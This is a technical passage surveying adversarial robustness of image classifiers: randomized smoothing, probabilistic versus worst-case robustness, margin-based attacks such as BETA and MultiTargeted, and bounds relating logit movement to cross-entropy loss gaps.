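The zeros are due to the 3.8σ limit on the radius. At σ = 0.25, for example, 100,000 copies are not enough to certify a radius above 0.95. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%, from a classifier that got 67% of unperturbed images right.

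More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that for some data a classifier can be perfect before smoothing, but no smoothed classifier can be. For example, suppose that in one dimension class A occupies an interval of length 1 and class B everything else. When noise with σ = 0.5 is added to the point at the centre of the interval, the result stays inside the interval 68% of the time, so g returns A. With σ = 1 it stays inside only 38% of the time, so g returns B there and everywhere else.

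The choice of norm also limits these guarantees. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R implies an ℓ∞ certificate of only R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 3/255. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that using any of a wide range of other noise distributions does not remove this dependence on d. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, and prove that doubling an image's width and height can double the ℓ2 radius. But this also quadruples d, so the implied ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

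### Probabilistic robustness

From here on, ε is the radius of the ball again, and δ is the largest share of random perturbations that may cause an error. A classifier f is probabilistically robust at x if

P(f(x + r) ≠ y) ≤ δ

where r is drawn at random from a stated distribution within the ε-ball. With uniform noise and δ = 0.01, the classifier has to give the right class in at least 99% of the ball's volume.

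Randomised smoothing uses f's behaviour under noise to prove a guarantee about g that holds for every small perturbation of its input. Probabilistic robustness only sets a requirement on a classifier's behaviour under noise, and does not limit the effect of the worst perturbation.

The notation varies here too. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses ρ for the tolerated share. *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses ε, a third meaning of that letter. An early proposal, *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), also uses ε for a failure probability, but takes the probability over the inputs a network receives in use.

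Huang and colleagues prove that deciding exactly whether a network meets the definition is PP-complete. The class PP includes all of NP and co-NP, so an exact check is no easier than verifying classification robustness. Estimating the failure rate by sampling is simple, however. If the network classifies the input correctly under all of 688 random perturbations, the failure rate is below 1% with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

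Their sampling test, as printed, uses the variance of a single trial, δ(1 − δ), where it should use the standard deviation. At δ = 0.01 the standard deviation is about ten times the variance, so the test passes a network just over the limit about 43% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

### Worst-case and probabilistic scores in PRBench

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers 229 models trained with 13 methods, across seven datasets and ten network designs. The team measured worst-case accuracy with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. To measure probabilistic robustness, they drew 100 random perturbations for each test image and reported both the average share that moved the image out of the right class and the share of images that met a given δ.

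The table below gives results, in per cent, for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The attack and the random noise both have an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. "CVaR" is Robey and colleagues' training method, which concentrates on the random perturbations with the highest loss. The last column is the product of the first and third.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Right under random noise, images first classified correctly | Images meeting δ = 0.01, same images | Right under random noise, all images |
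|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 88.7 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 83.5 |

The first three networks classify images correctly under almost all random noise, but AutoAttack makes them misclassify every image. A network can therefore have a probabilistic score of 99% and a worst-case score of zero. The CVaR network kept 33% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

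Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target it separately. That conclusion depends on which images one counts. Their probabilistic scores leave out images that the network misclassified before any noise, whereas their worst-case scores include them. Over all images, the standard network gives the right answer under noise of 8/255 more often than the adversarially trained one, 92.6% against 83.5%, because it starts with higher accuracy. (This product ignores the few cases in which noise corrects a mistake.)

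Adversarial training does help at larger radii. With random noise of radius 0.12, almost four times 8/255, the standard network is right about 45% of the time over all images and the adversarially trained one about 80%.

The share of images meeting δ = 0.01 is also less precise than it looks, because 100 samples are too few to test a 1% limit on a single image. An image with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 40% of the time.

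### What an adversary can do with the remaining share

An adversary chooses a perturbation rather than drawing one at random, so a small failing region offers little protection. The 784-pixel linear classifier described earlier is an extreme case. The worst perturbation of 0.1 per pixel changes its prediction, but uniform noise within the same limit does so with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. The classifier therefore satisfies the probabilistic definition for any practical δ, even though an adversary who knows the weights can always change its prediction.

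Robey and colleagues trained a network for this goal on CIFAR-10, and it shows the same contrast. For 88.6% of test images, it classified at least 99% of sampled perturbations of radius 8/255 correctly, but its accuracy under a PGD attack at that radius was 0.7%. PGD-trained networks scored 82.3% on the first measure and 47.1% on the second.

Even an attacker who can only add random noise may succeed by trying repeatedly. If 1% of perturbations cause an error and the system allows 100 independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability 63%. A suitable δ therefore depends on how many attempts are possible.

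Advocates of the weaker definition are mostly concerned with disturbances such as sensor noise, rain on a lens or a change of light, where no attacker picks the worst case. Engineers commonly set a tolerable failure rate for such events rather than require that they never cause an error. Huang and colleagues add that the worst-case requirement often fails almost everywhere and then gives no information about ordinary disturbances. They cite a well-trained ImageNet network for which more than 90% of the balls of radius 2/255 contain an error.

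The other argument is that allowing δ to be above zero preserves more accuracy. In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, their network classified 93.8% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84.4% for a network trained with PGD. They also analyse two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions, with random perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball. For any fixed δ above zero, but not for δ = 0, the accuracy that the best linear classifier loses shrinks towards zero as the number of input values grows.

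In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, 99% of perturbations by volume move a linear score in the harmful direction by less than 4.2% as much as the worst perturbation does. Allowing errors on 1% of perturbations is therefore like reducing the adversary's radius by about 96%. Even if δ is one in a million, the effective radius is only 8.6% of ε. The loss of accuracy largely disappears because the requirement is much weaker, and the requirement weakens further as the input dimension grows.

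### If nobody knows the noise distribution

A probabilistic guarantee holds only for a particular distribution of perturbations, and engineers rarely know which distribution a deployed system will face. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers a set of distributions and reports the lowest probability of a correct answer under any of them. The paper proves that this figure lies between worst-case robustness and the ordinary probabilistic score for any distribution in the set. If the set includes every distribution over the ball, the figure equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the most harmful perturbation.

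In practice, they train a flexible noise generator to cause as many errors as possible. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as a percentage of the images it classified correctly without noise. The noise in the third column can depend on the true class.

| ℓ∞ radius | Uniform noise | Trained noise | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7 | 95.6 | 34.9 |
| 8/255 | 99.3 | 86.5 | 6.3 |
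| 16/255 | 97.3 | 64.9 | 0.05 |

At 16/255, replacing uniform noise with trained noise raises the failure rate from 3% to 35%, so assuming the wrong distribution can make a classifier look much safer than it is.

The true minimum could be lower than Wang and colleagues' estimate, which they call conservative. In theory, letting the noise depend on the image as well as its class can only reduce the score. In their experiment at 16/255, doing so raised the score from 64.9% to 76.3%, so the training had not found the most harmful distribution.

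## When the highest loss is not a misclassification

An attack such as PGD usually searches for the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy loss, whereas robust accuracy depends on whether any allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. With two classes, the highest-loss perturbation causes a misclassification if any allowed perturbation does. With three or more, the highest-loss perturbation can leave the prediction correct while another perturbation in the same ball makes it wrong.

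### What one loss value settles

Let p be the probability that a classifier with K classes gives to the true class, so that the loss is −ln p. As noted earlier, the prediction is correct whenever p is above 1/2. If p is below 1/K, the other K − 1 classes share more than 1 − 1/K. Their average is then above 1/K, so at least one of them beats the true class. Therefore

loss < ln 2 means the prediction is correct, and loss > ln K means it is wrong

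Between these limits, whether the prediction is correct depends on how the other classes divide the remaining probability. If they share it equally, each gets (1 − p)/(K − 1), which is less than p when p is above 1/K, so the prediction is correct. If one class gets all of it, that class's probability, 1 − p, is more than p when p is below 1/2, so the prediction is wrong.

| Classes | Correct below | Wrong above | Undecided probabilities of the true class |
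|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | none |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 0.001 to 0.5 |

With two classes the limits coincide, which is why the loss alone determined the prediction of the linear classifier described earlier.

The same reasoning limits what a loss value says about the margin m. For a given margin, the loss is lowest when only one rival has any noticeable probability and highest when all the rivals tie:

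ln(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ loss ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)·e^(−m))

With ten classes, a loss of 1 is compatible with any margin from −0.54, a clear error, to 1.66, a fairly safe correct prediction.

The limits also apply to the highest loss in a ball. If it is below ln 2, the classifier has classification robustness at that input. If it is above ln K, the perturbation that produced it causes an error. If it is between the limits, an attacker can check the predicted class at the point of highest loss. A wrong class there shows that the classifier lacks classification robustness at that input, but if the class is correct, there may still be an error elsewhere in the ball.

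### Strong classification robustness as a limit on loss

Strong classification robustness, one of the four definitions that Casadio and colleagues compared, limits the highest loss. Since −ln p falls as p rises, the probability of the true class stays above the threshold τ exactly when the highest loss in the ball is below −ln τ. For τ = 0.52, the limit is 0.654, which is slightly stricter than ln 2.

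No threshold makes this equivalent to classification robustness when there are more than two classes. The threshold τ must be at least 1/2 to rule out every error, as explained earlier, but no higher than 1/K to accept every correct prediction. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives the true class a probability of 0.30 throughout the ball and never gives another class more than 0.01. Its prediction is always correct by a wide margin, but its loss of 1.204 is almost twice the limit for τ = 0.52.

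### Two counterexamples

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that an attacker should not maximise cross-entropy at all. One of their counterexamples compares two possible outputs for the same input, where the first class is the true one. With ten classes and an offset of 0.01, the outputs are:

| Output | True class | Second class | Each of the other eight | Loss | Prediction |
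|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker who could produce either output and wanted the higher loss would choose A, which is harmless. Its loss is high because the classifier is almost guessing, with the true class barely ahead of nine others. (Robey and colleagues call these vectors logits, but their loss formula treats the entries as probabilities.)

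This proves that loss can rank two outputs in the wrong order, but not that any classifier produces both outputs for inputs within one ball. To show that one can, the paper uses a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The unperturbed input is (0, −1), the true class is the first, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

| Perturbation | Logits | Probability of the true class | Loss | Margin |
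|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.551 | 1 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.379 | 0.970 | 0.2 |
| (0.566, 0.566) | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) | 0.399 | 0.920 | −0.131 |

The perturbation (0, 0.8) has the highest loss in the ball, yet the prediction stays correct. It uses the whole budget to lower the true logit, so the other two classes gain probability equally and neither overtakes the true class. The perturbation (0.566, 0.566) lowers the true logit by less but raises the third logit by the same amount, and the prediction changes to the third class. The second class has less probability than under (0, 0.8), which leaves the true class with slightly more and makes the loss lower.

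Robey and colleagues read the position of the maximum loss from a plot, and a short calculation confirms it. The loss increases with ln(2 cosh r₁) + r₂, which is highest at r₁ = 0 for any budget up to 1. The nearest decision boundary is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 away, but the perturbation with the highest loss leaves the classification correct at every budget below 1. An attacker who relied on that perturbation would overestimate the safe radius by 41%.

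An attacker who starts from random points and checks the class after every step might still find an error by luck, because errors fill about 4.7% of this ball. Gradient ascent from the unperturbed input never finds one, because it moves along the line r₁ = 0, where every allowed perturbation leaves the class correct.

The same thing happens with real images. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a ten-class network's outputs for two perturbed copies of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first copy, the true class has a probability of 30.3% and its closest rival 20.2%, so the prediction is correct with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the true class has 34.7% and a rival 57.5%, so the prediction is wrong even though the loss is lower, at 1.057. Both losses lie between ln 2 and ln 10, as they must when a correct prediction has a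 higher loss than a wrong one. One image can't show how often this happens, and neither copy necessarily has the highest loss within 8/255 of the original.

### Whether the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error

With cross-entropy and a fixed number of classes K, the loss of a correct prediction cannot exceed ln K, because the true class has a probability of at least 1/K. Robey and colleagues also remark that the highest loss can be arbitrarily large even when maximising it produces no adversarial example, which is false in this setting. In the ten-class example, shrinking the offset raises the loss of output A from 2.21 towards ln 10, or about 2.303. The loss can grow without limit only if the number of classes does too, as it does in the limit that Robey and colleagues take. Robey (2024) repeats the remark and the example unchanged in the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially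 Robust Deep Learning*.

Their argument also assumes that the surrogate loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Cross-entropy with natural logarithms is not, since output B has a 0-1 loss of 1 and a cross-entropy of 0.71. Dividing the cross-entropy by ln 2 makes it an upper bound, and a correct prediction can then have a loss of up to log₂ K, or 3.32 for ten classes.

Neither correction fixes the attack, because the counterexamples work whenever the same loss can come from a right or a wrong prediction, which is possible if K is above 2. But the correction does give an attacker a usable rule. With ten classes, any input with a loss above 2.303 is misclassified, so the attacker does not have to check the predicted class. An average loss above 2.303 over many inputs shows only that at least one of them is misclassified.

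### Maximising the margin against each wrong class

The remedy is to maximise a quantity whose sign matches the outcome. For each wrong class j, let

M_j = z_j − z_y

be its logit minus the true class's logit at x + r. The classifier makes an error exactly when at least one M_j is above zero. Robey and colleagues propose an attack called BETA (best targeted attack), which searches for the perturbation that maximises M_j for each wrong class separately, and then keeps the perturbation with the highest result.

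If these searches are exact, they find an error whenever one exists. If some allowed perturbation makes class j win, M_j is positive there, so the highest value over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is also positive, and the perturbation that reaches it causes an error. If the highest value is negative, every wrong class stays below the true class throughout the ball, so no allowed perturbation can cause an error. A highest value of zero means a tie, which their proof doesn't cover, and the outcome depends on how the classifier breaks it.

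In the linear example, the best perturbation for the second class is (−0.566, 0.566), and for the third class it is (0.566, 0.566). Both reach M = 0.131, so BETA succeeds with either.

The difference from cross-entropy is a single term. Because softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities,

M_j = −ln p_y + ln p_j

The first part is the cross-entropy loss, and the second increases with the probability assigned to one particular rival class. For the ten-class outputs, the highest M_j is ln(0.10/0.11) = −0.095 for A and ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.040 for B, so the attacker now prefers B, the misclassified output.

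*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains the same difference through gradients. A cross-entropy step pushes every wrong logit up in proportion to its current probability. If the true class has probability 0.4 and two rivals have 0.3 each, the step pushes the true logit down with weight 0.6 and each rival up with weight 0.3. A margin step against one rival pushes the true logit down and that rival up with weight 1 each, and gives the third logit no weight. Xie and colleagues see some value in both, because cross-entropy explores several directions while a margin concentrates on one. Their own attack maximises p_j − p_y for the leading wrong class j, which has the same sign as M_j and whose gradient is a weighted mixture of the cross-entropy and margin gradients.

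### Earlier margin attacks

Attackers used margins long before BETA. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and preferred one based on the difference between the target class's logit and the largest other logit. In one comparison on MNIST, the perturbations they found with cross-entropy had an average ℓ2 length of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but according to its table, attacks using cross-entropy always found an adversarial example, while attacks using three of the other objectives often did not.

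When any wrong class will do, the usual version of this loss follows whichever wrong class is ahead at the current step. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show how this can make the search miss an error, even for a linear classifier with one input. Suppose the two wrong classes have M₁ = −1 + 0.8r and M₂ = −1 − 1.2r, for r between −1 and 1. A search that starts above zero follows M₁ up to −0.2 at r = 1, where the prediction is still correct. A search that starts below zero follows M₂ up to 0.2 at r = −1, which is an error. Two random starts find this error 75% of the time, while running one search for each wrong class always finds it.

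Gowal and colleagues call the attack with one search per class MultiTargeted. They prove that it finds the best perturbation for any linear classifier, provided that the set of allowed inputs is convex, as a ball is. Robey and colleagues describe their own result as similar but valid for every function. However, they prove what the maximum would mean if somebody found it, not that a gradient search reaches it. Gowal and colleagues can prove that a gradient search does so only for classifiers that are linear in the ball. For a deep network, the search may stop short of the maximum, so an adversarial example may exist even when BETA fails to find one. The robust accuracy measured with BETA is therefore still an upper bound.

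### How much the choice of objective matters

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares three objectives using 20 steps of PGD. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Images | Cross-entropy | Margin against the leading wrong class | Margin against each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
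| CIFAR-10 | 48.27 | 49.13 | 51.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60 | 74.55 | 76.52 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.89 | 45.08 | 47.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 78.78 | 81.19 | 82.97 |

The order is the same on all four datasets. But attacking each wrong class takes many more searches, so some of the gain in the last column may come from the extra computation.

Gowal and colleagues controlled for this by giving both attacks the same number of gradient computations. On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, ordinary PGD at its best settings reduced accuracy to 44.51% and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%, a difference of 46 images in 10,000. On an MNIST network, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. They attributed the reversal to the MNIST network being far from linear around its inputs, so that more random starts helped more than a better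 objective. They also found that cross-entropy and the margin against the leading class performed about equally well on most models.

A margin-based attack can also find far fewer errors than PGD. Liu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, using 1,000 steps per attack. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, PGD raised the error rate to 49.2% and the margin-based Carlini–Wagner attack raised it to 52.6%. With an ℓ2 radius of 1, PGD reached 59.6% and Carlini–Wagner only 52.3%. Liu and colleagues argue that direct margin searches easily get stuck in local optima. Their own attack first lowers the probability of the true class, then takes probability away from the weaker rival classes. It reached 53.3% with the ℓ∞ radius and 64.1% with the ℓ2 radius. An attack can therefore miss errors even when its objective has the right maximum, because the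 search may not reach that maximum.

The results for BETA are consistent with this. Robey and colleagues tested it on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with perturbations of up to 8/255, 30 steps and one start per class. BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, so AutoAttack found errors on 3 to 17 more images out of 10,000. For the top model, BETA's estimate was 70.78% and AutoAttack's was 70.69%. BETA was about five times faster on average.

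This is strong evidence that attacking one wrong class at a time works well, but weaker evidence for BETA in particular. APGD-T, a component of AutoAttack that also targets one class at a time, matched BETA on one of the nine models and gave slightly lower estimates on the other eight, with the same number of steps.

Another of their experiments shows that BETA does not always reach the exact maximum. They trained a ResNet-18 on PGD examples and attacked two saved versions of it. On the version that did best during training, PGD with 40 steps left an accuracy of 45.91% and BETA with 10 steps left 43.64%. On the final version, PGD left 39.45% and BETA left 40.21%. An exact search over margins would find every error that PGD finds, so BETA must have stopped too early on some of those images.

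### The cost of trying every class

BETA needs K − 1 searches per input, while an ordinary attack needs one. With 30 steps per search, that is 270 gradient computations for a CIFAR-10 image and 29,970 for an ImageNet image with 1,000 possible classes. Each gradient computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the ImageNet attack would take about 60,000 passes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count 9,727 passes for AutoAttack, which limits its targeted searches to nine classes. Robey says the extra searches are particularly wasteful in training, because BETA computes a perturbation for every class and the training step uses only one.

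Most shortcuts attack only the classes that look most promising. Gao and colleagues try a few wrong classes in order of their logits and stop at the first success, which cuts the time by 76% on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on CIFAR-100. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes a different shortcut for attackers who see only a model's outputs. The attack starts by lowering the probability of the true class, then targets a wrong class once it has been the most probable wrong class for a set number of steps.

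If the attacker skips some classes, the equivalence that justified BETA no longer holds, because a skipped class may be the only one the attack could reach. The wrong class with the highest logit is not always the closest. In the earlier calculation of a safe radius, the third class was closer than the second despite its lower logit, because the difference between its logit and the true class's could change faster. To account for this when choosing targets, Melamed and colleagues take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, divide each M_j by the length of its gradient, and attack the nine classes that appear closest by this measure.

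This ranking is exact for a linear classifier with an ℓ2 budget. For deep networks it is an approximation, but it worked well on the robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models tested. Using 1,900 passes per image, the attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on several more. In two of the additional ImageNet cases, the target class that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so an attack that targeted only the top nine classes would not have tried it.

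## Bounding the gap between clean and adversarial loss

A bound on how far a perturbation can move a classifier's logits also bounds how much it can raise the cross-entropy loss. A rise in loss is much weaker evidence of how far the logits moved, because it reflects only the change in the true class's probability.

### From a change in the logits to a change in the loss

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of class probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the true class. The cat photograph used earlier had logits of 2, 1 and −1 and probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so its gradient is (−0.295, 0.259, 0.035). Raising the "dog" logit by a small amount raises the loss by about 0.259 times that amount, and lowering the "cat" logit by a small amount raises the loss by about 0.295 times that amount.

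If p is the probability of the true class, the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 2(1 − p), which is always below 2. Therefore

if no logit moves by more than δ, the loss moves by at most 2δ

This also follows without calculus. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_j − z_y) over all classes j. Each difference z_j − z_y rises by at most 2δ, so the sum grows by a factor of at most e^(2δ).

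Cross-entropy has a Lipschitz constant of 2 with respect to the ℓ∞ norm on the logits. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) derives the constant for every ℓp norm, including √2 for ℓ2. The same factors appeared in the safe-radius formulas.

The bound of 2δ is nearly exact when the classifier is badly wrong, but loose when it is confidently right. If p is the probability of the true class on the clean input, the largest possible rise in loss is ln(p + (1 − p)e^(2δ)), which occurs when the true logit falls by δ and all the others rise by δ. With δ = 0.5, the simple bound is 1, while the largest rise is 0.994 for p = 0.01, 0.620 for p = 0.5, and 0.159 for p = 0.9.

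If no logit changes by more than δ, no probability changes by more than δ/2. This follows from *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025), which proves that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every ℓp norm. Earlier work usually assumed a constant of 1 for ℓ2.

### From a change in the loss back to the prediction

Since the loss is −ln p, a rise of Δ multiplies the probability of the true class by e^(−Δ). The change in loss does not determine how the other logits moved. If the "dog" and "fox" logits of the cat photograph swap values, each moves by 2 and the loss stays the same, so a small loss gap cannot establish standard robustness. A rise of Δ does require at least one logit to move by Δ/2 or more, so a large gap proves that the output moved.

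The same rise in loss can imply different things about the prediction, depending on the starting loss. The last column uses the ln 2 and ln K thresholds, with K = 10 classes.

| Probability before | Loss before | Rise in loss | Probability after | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.55 | correct |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.5 | 0.36 | undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.3 | 0.09 | wrong |
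| 0.001 | 6.908 | 2.3 | 0.0001 | wrong, as before |

A rise in loss below ln(2p), where p is the starting probability of the correct class, cannot make the prediction wrong. This limit is 0.588 for p = 0.9 but only 0.182 for p = 0.6, and it never exceeds ln 2. Zhang, Huang and Xu (2019), in *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, state the general rule as a lemma: the ball contains no adversarial examples if the clean loss plus the largest change in loss within the ball is below a threshold that guarantees a correct prediction.

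They then propose reducing the total slope of the loss over the whole ball and claim, incorrectly, that this always increases the number of correctly classified points. Suppose the loss is high throughout the ball except for a narrow dip around the original image. The loss is steep only inside the dip, and as the dip narrows, its volume shrinks faster than its slope grows, provided the input has at least two values. The total slope then approaches zero while almost every point in the ball is misclassified. Limiting the loss gap requires a limit on the steepest slope or on how far the output can move.

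### Nern and colleagues' bound for pretrained networks

Developers often train a network on a large dataset, freeze it, and train only a new final layer for another task. This is called linear probing. The frozen part turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x), its representation, and the new layer multiplies h(x) by a weight matrix W to get the logits. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove that the movement of the representation limits the loss gap. For cross-entropy and a single image, their bound is

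loss gap ≤ 2 · (largest ‖W_i‖₂) · (largest ‖h(x + r) − h(x)‖₂)

where W_i is the row of W that produces the logit of class i, and the last factor is the largest over all allowed perturbations. The proof has four steps:

1. The loss rises by at most twice the largest movement of any logit. (The printed proof covers a change in only one direction, but exchanging the two outputs gives the other.)
2. Each logit moves by the dot product of W_i with the movement of the representation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of their lengths.
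3. The perturbation that raises the loss most may not be the one that moves the representation most, but the second gives an upper limit for the first.
4. Averaging over n images gives a bound for the sample. Hoeffding's inequality extends it to the whole population of images by adding a margin for sampling error.

The last step requires a loss with an upper limit and images that were not used in training. With a limit of 10, a sample of 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.136.

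A small example shows why the bound is loose. Suppose the "cat" row of W is (3, 0), the "dog" row is (0, 3), and a cat photograph has the representation (1, 0.5). The logits are 3 and 1.5, and the loss is 0.201. If the representation can move by 0.3 in any direction, the bound on the loss gap is 2 × 3 × 0.3 = 1.8, but the true gap is 0.385. The bound allows both logits to move by 0.9 at once, but lowering "cat" by that much and raising "dog" by that much require moving the representation in different directions. The bound also uses the steepest possible slope of the loss, but the loss is less steep here because the classifier is fairly confident.

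Nern and colleagues tested the bound on two adversarially trained networks. One was pretrained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and the other on ImageNet. They trained new final layers for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, a set of landscape photographs in six classes. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 network and 1/255 for the ImageNet network. The bounds below follow from their figures for the weights and the movement.

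| Pretraining | New task | Largest row of W | Average movement of h | Average loss gap | Bound on the gap | Bound divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 4.6 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19.4 | 24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 3.1 | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 | 14 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 59.7 | 14 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 2.0 | 53.2 | 9.4 | 213 | 23 |
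| ImageNet | Intel Image | 1.4 | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 | 55 |

The bound held in all six cases, but it was 12 to 55 times the measured gap. Even the smallest average bound, 6.5, is more than nine times ln 2, so these bounds cannot show that predictions stay correct. Nern and colleagues estimated both the gap and the movement with 20 steps of PGD, so the true values may be higher.

How far the representation moves is still a useful warning. Measuring it requires no labels, so a developer can do so before training the new layer. For the ImageNet network, the movement was 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, whose images were enlarged from 28 × 28 to 256 × 256. The loss gap was also largest on Fashion-MNIST. Six cases are too few to establish how reliable this warning is.

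Penalising large weights in the new layer reduced the loss gap. For the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, the penalty cut the largest row of W from 4.4 to 2.1 and the gap from 0.74 to 0.46. Nern and colleagues interpret this as a smaller loss of robustness. But as in the linear examples, shrinking the weights can change the loss gap without changing any prediction.

### Their test for an unchanged class

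Nern and colleagues also give a condition that does not involve the loss. The predicted class y stays the same if

largest ‖h(x + r) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ smallest over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

Because the final layer is linear, the right-hand side is the exact distance from h(x) to that layer's nearest decision boundary. In the cat example this distance is 1.5/4.243 = 0.354, so moving h(x) by 0.3 cannot change the class. The loss bound could not rule out a change of class, because it allowed the loss to reach 2.0.

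| Pretraining | New task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Images that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

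Every image that met the condition kept its class under PGD. The condition misses many other images that also keep their class, since the representation may move a long way without moving towards a boundary. It is still much more informative than the loss bound, and for the ImageNet network it covers more than half of the images in Intel Image.

Both results apply to any network that ends in a linear layer, but a measurement made before the transfer is relevant only if the representation stays frozen. When Nern and colleagues retrained the whole CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.2%, up from 70.9% with linear probing. However, the average movement of the representation rose from 0.98 to 8.93, and accuracy under PGD fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. Retraining the ImageNet network for the same task improved robustness, as the movement fell from 15.7 to 12.6 and accuracy under PGD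 rose from about 16% to 38%.

### The steepest slope of the loss as a penalty and a certificate

A different approach is to limit L, the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the input. Finlay and colleagues used their bound of εL on the loss gap to design a training method that penalizes the largest loss gradient in each batch of images. The table shows their results for one network design on CIFAR-10, in the ℓ2 norm. All four networks misclassified about 4% of unperturbed images.

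| Training | Largest loss gradient on test images | Median size of a successful attack | Error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2 | 0.09 | 54.0% |
| FGSM examples | 35.8 | 0.18 | 24.6% |
| One-step ℓ2 examples | 32.1 | 0.30 | 13.5% |
| One-step ℓ2 examples, slope penalty and tanh layer | 9.2 | 0.56 | 12.1% |

Networks with smaller gradients withstood larger perturbations. Besides its slope penalty, the last network differs from the third in having a tanh layer that limits the size of its logits, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

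Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, turn the same bound into a certificate. Let ℓ₀ be a value such that any loss below it guarantees a correct prediction. Then no perturbation can cause an error unless its size is at least

(ℓ₀ − loss at x) / L

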